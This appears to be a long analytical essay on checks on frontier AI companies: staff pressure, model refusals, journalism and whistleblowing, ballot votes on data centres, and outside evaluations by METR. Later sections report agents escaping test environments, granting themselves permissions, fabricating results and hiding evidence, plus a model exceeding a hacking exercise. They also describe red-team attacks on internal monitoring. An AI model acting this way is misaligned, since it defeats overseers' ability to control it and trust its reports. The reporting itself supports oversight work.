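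The staff had some good reasons to rebel. The board had made a drastic decision and would not explain it, so employees could not judge whether it was justified. But they also had money at stake. A planned sale of employee shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's departure put the sale in doubt. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

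Whoever was right about Altman, the episode showed that a board can dismiss the chief executive effectively only if enough employees keep working afterwards. This weakens boards as overseers, even though the formal power of dismissal gives them more control over an AI company than almost anyone else has. Directors who want to use that power again should have their evidence ready and persuade some senior staff first, though doing so gives the chief executive more time to organise resistance. Employees can be captured by their company's success, as regulators can, and a more powerful workforce will use its power for whatever it wants.

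### When the chief executive signs too

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the speed of this research, and did not ask any company to slow down yet.

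The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 1,171 at a later count and eventually 1,324. Among the signers were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening:

| Company | Signers | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
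|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The share among researchers was probably higher, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Signing was therefore safe for most employees of those two companies, but it put no pressure on their managers because it made no demand that they could refuse.

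Critics asked why people who run AI companies needed the government to stop them. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects several versions of this complaint, along with the suspicion that leading companies wanted rules that would keep newcomers out. The signers replied that they faced a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone might be safer if all developers slowed down together, but a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. Vie McCoy of OpenAI said the statement asked the government for something AI companies could not do on their own.

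This justifies refusing to stop alone, but the executives had other options. Amodei could have promised that Anthropic would pause for a month if OpenAI, Google and Meta did the same. If they had refused, he would have lost nothing. Competition law makes such agreements risky, but the executives could have started by publishing a draft of the conditions for a slowdown. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

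Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the statement's wording was far too soft. He objected to the opening claim that a better future was "not guaranteed", when experts disagreed over whether the chance of AI destroying civilization was 2% or 90%. He wrote that someone would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed like that about it. Zvi agreed that the statement understated the danger but thought stronger language would have lost too many signatures.

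The signers did make the worry hard to deny. A legislator who hears that only outsiders fear automated AI research can now point to the chief scientists of three leading developers. Schulman said he signed to create "common knowledge". But six weeks later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) still described AI leaders as urging governments and rivals to impose restraint. An executive's signature is useful evidence in a hearing, but employees who want their own company to change have to name something it can do without waiting for the federal government.

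### How automation weakens the threat

Threatening to leave gives employees bargaining power only while the company needs them. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code. The company put the figure for September at over 90% in an October securities filing reported by Infobae. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

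Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and needs 600 of them to keep a training programme going. If 401 walk out, the programme stops. Once AI agents take over enough of the work for 100 people to run it, 901 have to walk out to stop it. The company can also choose to keep the 100 it considers most loyal.

Automation may increase employees' bargaining power before it reduces it. According to the same filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. As long as engineers have to direct the agents and review their work, a day's strike delays far more work than it would have two years ago, but employees lose that leverage when agents can do the supervising too.

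Lovely therefore argues that AI workers' power is near its peak and that they should use it while they can. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn much the same. But Lovely doubts that employees could turn their companies away from automating research, because that is what the companies want most. Fear can also weaken employees well before machines replace them. Emily Mazo, who studies tech labour at Columbia University, told Bansal that layoffs and talk of automated programming have made tech workers feel much less secure than they did five or ten years ago.

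Employees can exchange temporary power for lasting rights, such as a seat on an ethics body or on the board. DeepMind's history shows how easily such rights can lapse. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed that no military would use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Lovely writes that the ethics board met only once, in 2015. A new agreement would need someone outside the company who could enforce it after the employees had lost the power to strike.

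### Whether AI models could refuse instead

Large crimes by governments and companies have usually needed the help of many people, any of whom might refuse. In August 1991, for example, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power, but their coup collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader needs fewer people to agree.

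Anthropic addresses this problem in Claude's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that sets out the character and values the company trains its models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has traditionally required. Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks.

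A model has some advantages over a human objector. It has no mortgage, visa or unvested shares, and a manager can't threaten its career. It can also refuse at any hour, including when no employee is watching. If Anthropic successfully trains a disposition to refuse, every copy of the model will have it.

The shared training is also the main weakness. If a scheme needs 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that they all cooperate is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one model do the work instead, and there is a 5% chance that training has taught the model to recognise and refuse such a scheme, the chance that they all cooperate is 95%. Real employees influence one another, so their refusals aren't independent either, but they are less closely linked than those of copies that share one set of weights.

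The constitution also gives Claude fewer options than an employee has. Claude may object openly and decline a task, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist retraining or shutdown. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, because the company doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough. These limits are sensible, because a model that fought its developer whenever it felt morally certain would be very dangerous when it was wrong. But they mean that Claude's refusal alone does not alert anyone outside the company.

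A model's refusal is a stronger check on customers than on the developer. A government agency that buys access to Claude can rephrase its request or switch to another supplier, but it usually can't retrain the model. Anthropic can retrain the model or use a different one. Its constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialised one, and developers often keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with almost any request.

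A developer could make a model's refusals harder to ignore by sending a record of every serious one to its board and an outside evaluator before anyone retrains the model. The evaluator could then ask what the model had refused to do and who had requested it.

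## The press and public pressure

An employee whose company doesn't address her concerns can still talk to a reporter. Reporters can't order a developer to do anything, but their stories reach people who have some power over it, such as investors, members of Congress and employees it needs to keep. Campaigners and voters rely on the same stories because few of them will see internal records such as training logs.

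### From a source to a reaction

Reporting that changes a company's conduct usually takes four steps. A source gives a reporter a document or a firsthand account. The reporter looks for corroboration, such as a second witness, a paper record or the company's answer to a question. The outlet publishes the story, and someone with power reacts to it. Reporters therefore handle disclosure and part of verification, while other people do most of the judging and all of the correcting.

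Press coverage often prompts no reaction from anyone with power. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) describes mixed results from earlier research. Russian companies improved their governance after critical coverage in the British and American press, apparently because the publicity put pressure on Russian regulators as well as on the companies. But other researchers found that companies did not change executive pay in response to press coverage.

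When legislators do react, they often get their facts from reporters. A letter from Senator Warren and Representative Trahan to Sam Altman cites the New York Times, Reuters, Ars Technica and CNBC in its footnotes.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on who uncovers corporate wrongdoing comes from accounting scandals. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against large American companies and removed any that looked frivolous, such as suits that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They then used news searches, which returned about 800 articles per case, to identify who first brought each fraud to light. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's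 management or board.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

The auditors and the SEC, whose job was to catch fraud, together found fewer than one case in five. The press did much better in large cases, and its share rose to 24% when the researchers weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed. They suggest that a scoop about a famous company does more for a journalist's career. Three of the 17 journalists they traced (18%) had won a promotion within a year, compared with 10% of colleagues in similar jobs, though this is a very small sample.

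The 13% figure leaves out most stories based on leaks. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when an article cited no source, named or anonymous, for its information. If a reporter quoted an anonymous employee, the employee got the credit. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive most people remember as the whistleblower.

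A reporter who suspects accounting fraud can start with the accounts that a listed company has to publish. AI companies publish no comparable record of what their internal models do. Reporters working unaided therefore probably discover well below 13% of AI problems, their share for fraud, and employees well above their 17%. Regulators would also struggle to match the 13% of frauds that industry regulators discovered, since those regulators often came across fraud while using inspection powers that no American regulator has over frontier models.

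Financial rewards clearly encouraged employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, but 14% in other industries. This supports the rewards that Beri and Baker propose for AI, at least where the conduct is illegal.

The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many stayed hidden. It also measures exposure after the event, which is still useful in fraud cases because investors can sell and courts can award damages. On average, share prices fell by about 20% in the two days around the revelation. Google and Meta have long been publicly traded, and Anthropic has been since November 2026, so their share prices could also respond to bad news. But investors sell when they expect to lose money, and a story that a company has a dangerously powerful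 model might make some of them buy.

### What happens when a newspaper closes

Reporters may also deter wrongdoing they never write about, because managers know it could be reported. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the violations that companies decided against. Heese and colleagues instead studied how companies behaved after a newspaper closed.

The study covered 33 closures of American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 factories, shops and other facilities in 49 counties. It measured how each facility's federal violations changed from the three years before the closure to the three years after, and compared this with the change at facilities where no newspaper had closed. If penalties rose by 20% near a closed newspaper and by 5% elsewhere, for example, this method would attribute 15 percentage points of the increase to the closure.

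After a local newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. The gap between the two figures suggests the additional violations were more serious. The increase appeared one and two years after the closure and was concentrated in counties that had only one local newspaper and at facilities of more prominent companies.

A failing local economy could both close a newspaper and lead factory managers to break the law. To rule out this explanation, the researchers used the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers but gave factories no reason to break the law. Newspaper closures linked to Craigslist's arrival had the same effect. The estimates may be too low, because they include only violations that the authorities detected, and the authorities may detect fewer in a county without a newspaper.

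This is the best evidence that press attention can change decisions before anyone gets hurt. The finding about prominent companies is encouraging for AI, since few companies are more prominent than OpenAI or Google. But dozens of outlets cover the frontier developers, so losing any one would probably matter little. Federal agencies also enforced the rules that were broken, and more than half of the violations concerned workplace safety. A plant manager who skips a safety check knows that a worker could tell the local paper and that an inspector could then fine the plant. An AI executive who gives an unreleased model more access to the company's systems may not be breaking any rule, and the few people who know about it may all hold shares in the company.

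### Six days in May 2024

OpenAI's exit agreements, including the one that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, show how quickly press coverage can have an effect. On Friday 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that she had seen the agreement and that it barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose vested shares that were probably worth millions of dollars.

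Altman apologised on X the next day and said he had not known about the provision. The following Wednesday, Piper published leaked company documents. According to Business Insider, they included April 2023 incorporation papers, signed by Altman, for the company that handles OpenAI's shares. The papers gave that company sweeping powers over former employees' equity. Altman's signature made his denial much harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read every clause.

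On the same Wednesday, Altman and two other executives answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It removed the clause from its standard contract and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company. According to NBC Los Angeles, the exception was people whose agreements also bound the company not to criticise them.

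OpenAI did this without an order from any court or regulator, largely under pressure from its own staff, who raised concerns after reading Vox's report. Many held shares and could expect to face the same contract one day. Six months earlier, more than 700 of them had threatened to leave for Microsoft, so the executives had good reason to take them seriously.

The story also mattered because the agreements had been keeping other people quiet. Kokotajlo and his co-signatories warned about OpenAI the following month. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the New York Times article about them, and Microsoft denied that complaint at the time. It suggested that the charges seemed thin because the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. Removing such clauses may do more for accountability than many individual disclosures.

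### More than two dozen sources in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that in internal tests the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some thought the problem was technical and fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

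Neither company called the report false. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These replies support the general concern but do not confirm the claims about what particular models had done.

Politicians reacted within a day. Mills (2026) collected statements from four senators in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year. Chris Van Hollen said Congress had to step up, and Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development. All four were in the Senate minority and could not bring a bill to a vote on their own.

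| | Exit agreements, May 2024 | Unreleased models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The contract, and papers with executives' signatures | Accounts from more than two dozen unnamed people |
| Who could check it | Anyone who had received the contract, or a lawyer | Almost nobody outside the two companies |
| What a remedy would involve | Deleting a clause and releasing former staff from it | Delaying or abandoning models worth billions of dollars |
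| Who could push for it | Employees with shares at stake | Congress, or employees willing to stop work |
| First response | OpenAI dropped the clause within six days | Four senators issued statements within about a day |

The evidence about the contracts was stronger, but that may not be the main reason for the difference. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, so giving up the right to do so cost it almost nothing. Even if Axios had obtained a full set of test logs, acting on them would still have cost both companies an enormous amount of money. Better documents would have made the danger harder to deny, but someone would still have had to force the companies to act or persuade them that the delay was worth the cost.

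It's also hard to judge how much two dozen sources prove. They may have reached the same view independently, or they may all have read the same alarming memo. Even 30 employees would be fewer than one in 500 of the roughly 16,000 people who list OpenAI or Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn. The report is more credible because hundreds of the companies' employees had publicly signed a milder warning in July, and because named researchers such as Evan Hubinger had said similar things. A reader can reasonably conclude that serious concern is common among people who know the models, but not that the models are uncontrollable.

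### What voters decided about data centres

Most people have no say in what AI companies train, but many can vote on where the companies build data centres. On 3 November 2026, American towns and counties held 41 votes on data centres. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* that the side favouring limits won every vote except the one in Harwood, North Dakota.

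Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. Of these 40 results, 31 were legally binding. Voters had also sided against data centres in all six local votes earlier in the year.

Voters rejected data centres for reasons that had little to do with how AI models behave. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger over utility costs and pollution. A developer could address many of these complaints by paying for its own power station and using less water, without changing how it trains or tests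 its models.

The votes could still slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but companies can build elsewhere or rent computing power in a place where nobody objects. For example, a developer that needs sites in five of 100 suitable counties can find them all unless more than 95 counties refuse, although each refusal may delay it and push it towards a worse site.

The voters could veto a decision before it took effect, which most overseers of AI cannot do. In Grove City, Ohio, according to Bonatesta, voters must now approve any development that exceeds set limits on land (50 acres), power (20 megawatts) or daily water use (500,000 gallons). Residents could ask for this because a planned data centre is visible in advance and local law already governs land use, whereas a training run requires no planning permission. A rough equivalent would be a law requiring developers to announce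 very large training runs some months ahead, so that legislators and outside experts had a specific plan to object to. The announcement alone would help, since at present the public may not learn that a model exists until the company has finished it.

### A statement on the eve of a share sale

The Center for AI Safety timed its criticism of Anthropic for when the company needed the public's money. It published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

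The signatories were an unusually broad group, which makes them hard to dismiss as one faction. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and three mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. Max Tegmark, who has long campaigned against reckless AI development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. However, some signatories were competitors or potential competitors. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

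Constantin (2026), in *Not a safe AI company*, sets out the organisers' three charges:

- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anyone can check the second charge by comparing versions of the policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic's models need as they become more capable. According to Just Security, earlier versions promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures, and this promise almost entirely disappeared from the 2026 revision. Anthropic's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That is a coherent reason, but it means Anthropic's caution now depends on what its competitors do. The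 lobbying charge is less clear-cut, because Anthropic had publicly endorsed California's SB 53.

Anthropic changed the policy while many people were praising it for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The dispute made an easier news story because it had a deadline and someone to blame, but the revised policy probably matters more to how Anthropic will handle its next dangerous model.

The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever, according to the Center for AI Safety's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The statement didn't frighten investors away, though nobody can know what the shares would have fetched without it. It asked readers to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power but named nothing the company could do to satisfy its critics.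 A demand to restore the pause commitment by a certain date would have been easier for investors to raise and harder for Anthropic to ignore.

### Protests and boycotts

Protesters have made more specific demands without much success. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter held a hunger strike for about a month outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop building ever more powerful AI. Reporters covered the strike, but the company kept building it.

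A boycott at least costs a company money. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly in protest at a political donation by OpenAI's president. If a million people each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, but Anthropic raised more than 300 times as much in its share sale. Most people who give up one chatbot switch to another, so a boycott can reward the more careful of two developers but does little to slow both. Customers also can't boycott a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers.

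Public pressure has therefore worked best on things that people can see, such as a contract, a building or a product. Its effect on training and internal use is much less certain. Anthropic delayed a training run in 2026, after months of public alarm, and OpenAI tightened its release rules. But both companies had also suffered serious security incidents, and their own staff were worried, so an outsider can't tell how much public pressure contributed.

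### Leaks and claims that reporters cannot check

Public knowledge of unreleased models depends heavily on luck. People outside Anthropic first heard of its Mythos model because Fortune found material the company had accidentally exposed in its web publishing system. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, acknowledge that Anthropic was right to warn others about the model's hacking abilities. They object that the 12 technology and finance companies and 40 other organisations it chose to help it respond included no group that works on AI accountability. They run an alliance of such groups, so they have an interest in being invited. Even so, companies that profit from AI are unlikely to be the first to argue against building the next model.

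Sources also choose what to leak. An engineer who opposes a launch may describe the worst test result and leave out ten good ones, while a company may brief a friendly reporter on the good ones. A reporter can read the whole of a leaked contract, but she may have no way to tell whether a frightening transcript from a model came from a normal run or from a test designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Even reports of what people believe can be disputed. The day after its report on unreleased models, Axios published a story about views inside Anthropic on how much control people would eventually hand over to AI. Dario Amodei replied publicly that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Readers could compare the story with his reply, but they have no similar way to check reporting on a test result that a company keeps secret.

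Reporters could reduce this problem by asking for claims that someone can check later. A board member or a senator can ask a precise question about the claim that "in October the model disabled its monitoring in 12 of 400 runs, and the launch team knew", while "the model is out of control" is too vague to confirm. News outlets could also pay independent researchers to read leaked logs before publication, as newspapers already ask accountants to read leaked accounts.

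### Publishers with AI companies as customers

Many publishers now earn money from the companies they cover. OpenAI has paid news organisations for the right to use their articles, and the Wall Street Journal reported that its parent company's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Vox's parent company announced a deal on 29 May 2024, less than two weeks after Piper's first story on the exit agreements. Axios agreed in January 2025 to let OpenAI fund new local newsrooms.

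Local newspapers have traditionally earned around 60% of their revenue from advertising. Heese and colleagues cite research showing that these newspapers slant their coverage in favour of local companies, apparently because those companies buy advertisements. A licensing deal could have a similar effect, especially on a publisher with few other sources of income.

Vox and Axios both published damaging stories about OpenAI despite their deals with the company, and The Atlantic ran David Robinson's resignation essay after signing its own. These examples show that a deal doesn't guarantee silence, but not whether an editor somewhere dropped a weaker story because it wasn't worth the trouble. Some outlets have the opposite conflict of interest. The New York Times, which reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings, has been suing the company over copyright since 2023. Readers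 can judge such stories better if each one mentions the deal or the lawsuit.

### Fatigue and political money

Repeated warnings lose their force when no action follows. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. He called for a pause again in November, after the Axios report. Someone who has read the same warning three times in three months may reasonably conclude that it is exaggerated, or that nobody can do anything about it. Scorah and Petras quote a funder who compares the work of AI accountability groups to "whack-a-mole", with too many groups chasing too many problems.

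Organisations can counter this by collecting what reporters have found. In June 2025 two non-profits published *The OpenAI Files*, which combined press coverage, legal documents and insiders' accounts of OpenAI's leadership and safety culture (Nolan, 2025). A legislator's assistant can use such a collection months after the original stories have dropped out of the news.

Legislators also have to think about re-election. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. Spending on this scale can make other politicians hesitate to support strict rules even if the fund never advertises against them, because they have seen it target Bores. Anthropic put $20 million into a group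 on the other side in February 2026.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Campaign groups can also become targets. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. The subpoenas arose from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. OpenAI had countersued, arguing that Musk was using "bad-faith tactics" to slow it down, according to Fortune (2025).

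A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about the bill. Another subpoena went to the Midas Project, one of the two groups behind *The OpenAI Files*. Its founder said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

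Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that this raised fair questions about who was funding it. He added that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career.

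Kwon's argument justifies some of what OpenAI asked for. A company can fairly ask whether its opponent in court is paying a group that files a brief against it. But messages to legislators about a state bill have little to do with Musk's lawsuit, and a list of a group's contacts among journalists and former employees could expose the people who supply the press with information. A judge can narrow an excessive subpoena, but a group with three employees must first find a lawyer to request this. An OpenAI employee thinking of contacting such a group also has to consider whether the company might one day read her message.

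## Outside evaluators and investigators

A reporter can publish an alarming test log and a judge can order a developer to hand over the rest of it, but neither is likely to know what it means. Someone has to read the surrounding records, rerun the test and know how such tests mislead people. Verification is therefore a separate job from disclosure and judgement, and other people have to trust whoever does it because they can't repeat the work.

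METR's reviews show how much an outsider can learn, and how much depends on terms that the developer has to accept.

### The terms of a review

Outside evaluators must first negotiate access. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one Anthropic employee. It also had ten business days to test the model and could read its reasoning. Evaluators don't always get that much access. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full chains of thought of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. If a model writes faulty code, its reasoning may be the best clue to whether the fault was deliberate.

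The two sides also agree on what the evaluation will cover. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 was a preliminary assessment of how well the model could do AI research, so it gives no reassurance about biological weapons. Someone told only that "outside experts tested the model" would not know this.

METR did the Mythos 5.1 assessment unpaid, whereas ordinary company auditors are paid by the companies they check. METR relies on donations, and its *Updates* page records about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026.

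For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators read an unredacted copy of the report and assessed what Anthropic had cut from the public version. This is useful even to readers who never see the missing passages, because someone with no stake in hiding them has said whether they matter.

Finally, the two sides need to agree on who controls publication. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1. It could also have vetoed a review that METR published on 20 October, or removed any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions.

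*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto for later work when it let six METR employees into its offices that month. The six have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can still require redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### What METR found inside four developers

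For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR used access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine what the AI agents could do, whether they might act against their developers' wishes, and whether the companies' monitoring would catch them.

The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal 'rogue deployment'", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going while engineers search for it, so the finding is less dramatic than it sounds. It is still serious, because the companies were already using these agents every day.

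The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, agents escaped from test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, fabricated results and tried to cover their tracks. The attempts to hide evidence are especially worrying because investigators usually start with the evidence agents leave behind.

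These incidents came from several developers, so one company's odd training method can't explain them all. But we can't tell from the 44 incidents how often agents misbehave without knowing the total number of runs. That total is known for a hacking exercise the AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. However, the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

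The advocacy article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* uses METR's findings to argue that Congress should make outside assessment mandatory. However, all four companies took part voluntarily. The better argument for a mandate is that developers can refuse a voluntary assessment.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, points out that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

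Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reaches this rating through a chain of claims:

- its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed;
- the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low;
- severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere and that nobody has discovered is very unlikely;
- if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would be at least somewhat likely to limit the harm.

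Jurkovic and his co-authors reviewed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating but disagreed about what justified it. This disagreement matters more with each new model. A company that has shown its safeguards work can reuse part of that argument for the next model, but an argument that its models are too weak to do much damage becomes less convincing as they improve.

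The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful reader of all 186 public pages could therefore have come away too reassured, even if every sentence in them was true. Even an outside expert would have needed the missing examples to correct that impression.

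But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they would have missed anything the company's staff had overlooked in the logs. In other work, METR has tested monitoring by attacking it, which is a better test than reading a company's description. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

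METR examined another part of the August report with much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report, and a reviewer who checks a company against its own rules can't stop it from changing them. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date its assessment covered. By then it had tested two newer Claude models.

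METR (2026) had taken a similar position in May, when it accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but said the report didn't adequately support it. Perhaps the risk was low each time and Anthropic made the case badly. But reviewers also find it easier to criticise a host's reasoning than to reject its conclusion, and outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart.

### Scoring documents without access

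Some outside evaluations don't require the developer's permission. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%.

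Scoring published frameworks is the most independent kind of review, because the developer can't withdraw access to the document or edit the scores, and other researchers can read the same text and challenge a mark. Scoring also reveals gaps. For example, if a framework omits the level of risk at which the company would stop, the company is free to decide that later, with a launch date approaching.

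However, a score measures only what a developer has promised. A developer that promised an outside review before every internal deployment and skipped half of them would score higher than one that promised nothing and arranged a review every time. Scores also go out of date. In February 2026, two months after the scores came out, Anthropic dropped most of its commitments to pause.

California's SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks. Public scores may be most useful for countering that incentive, because a company that weakens its framework will drop in the ranking.

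### Finding out why a model misbehaved

Most reviews assess how risky a model is. On 28 July 2026 METR went further, proposing that developers systematically log serious incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations into the worst ones.

Investigators would first work out which models took part, what safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause in the models' training and ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

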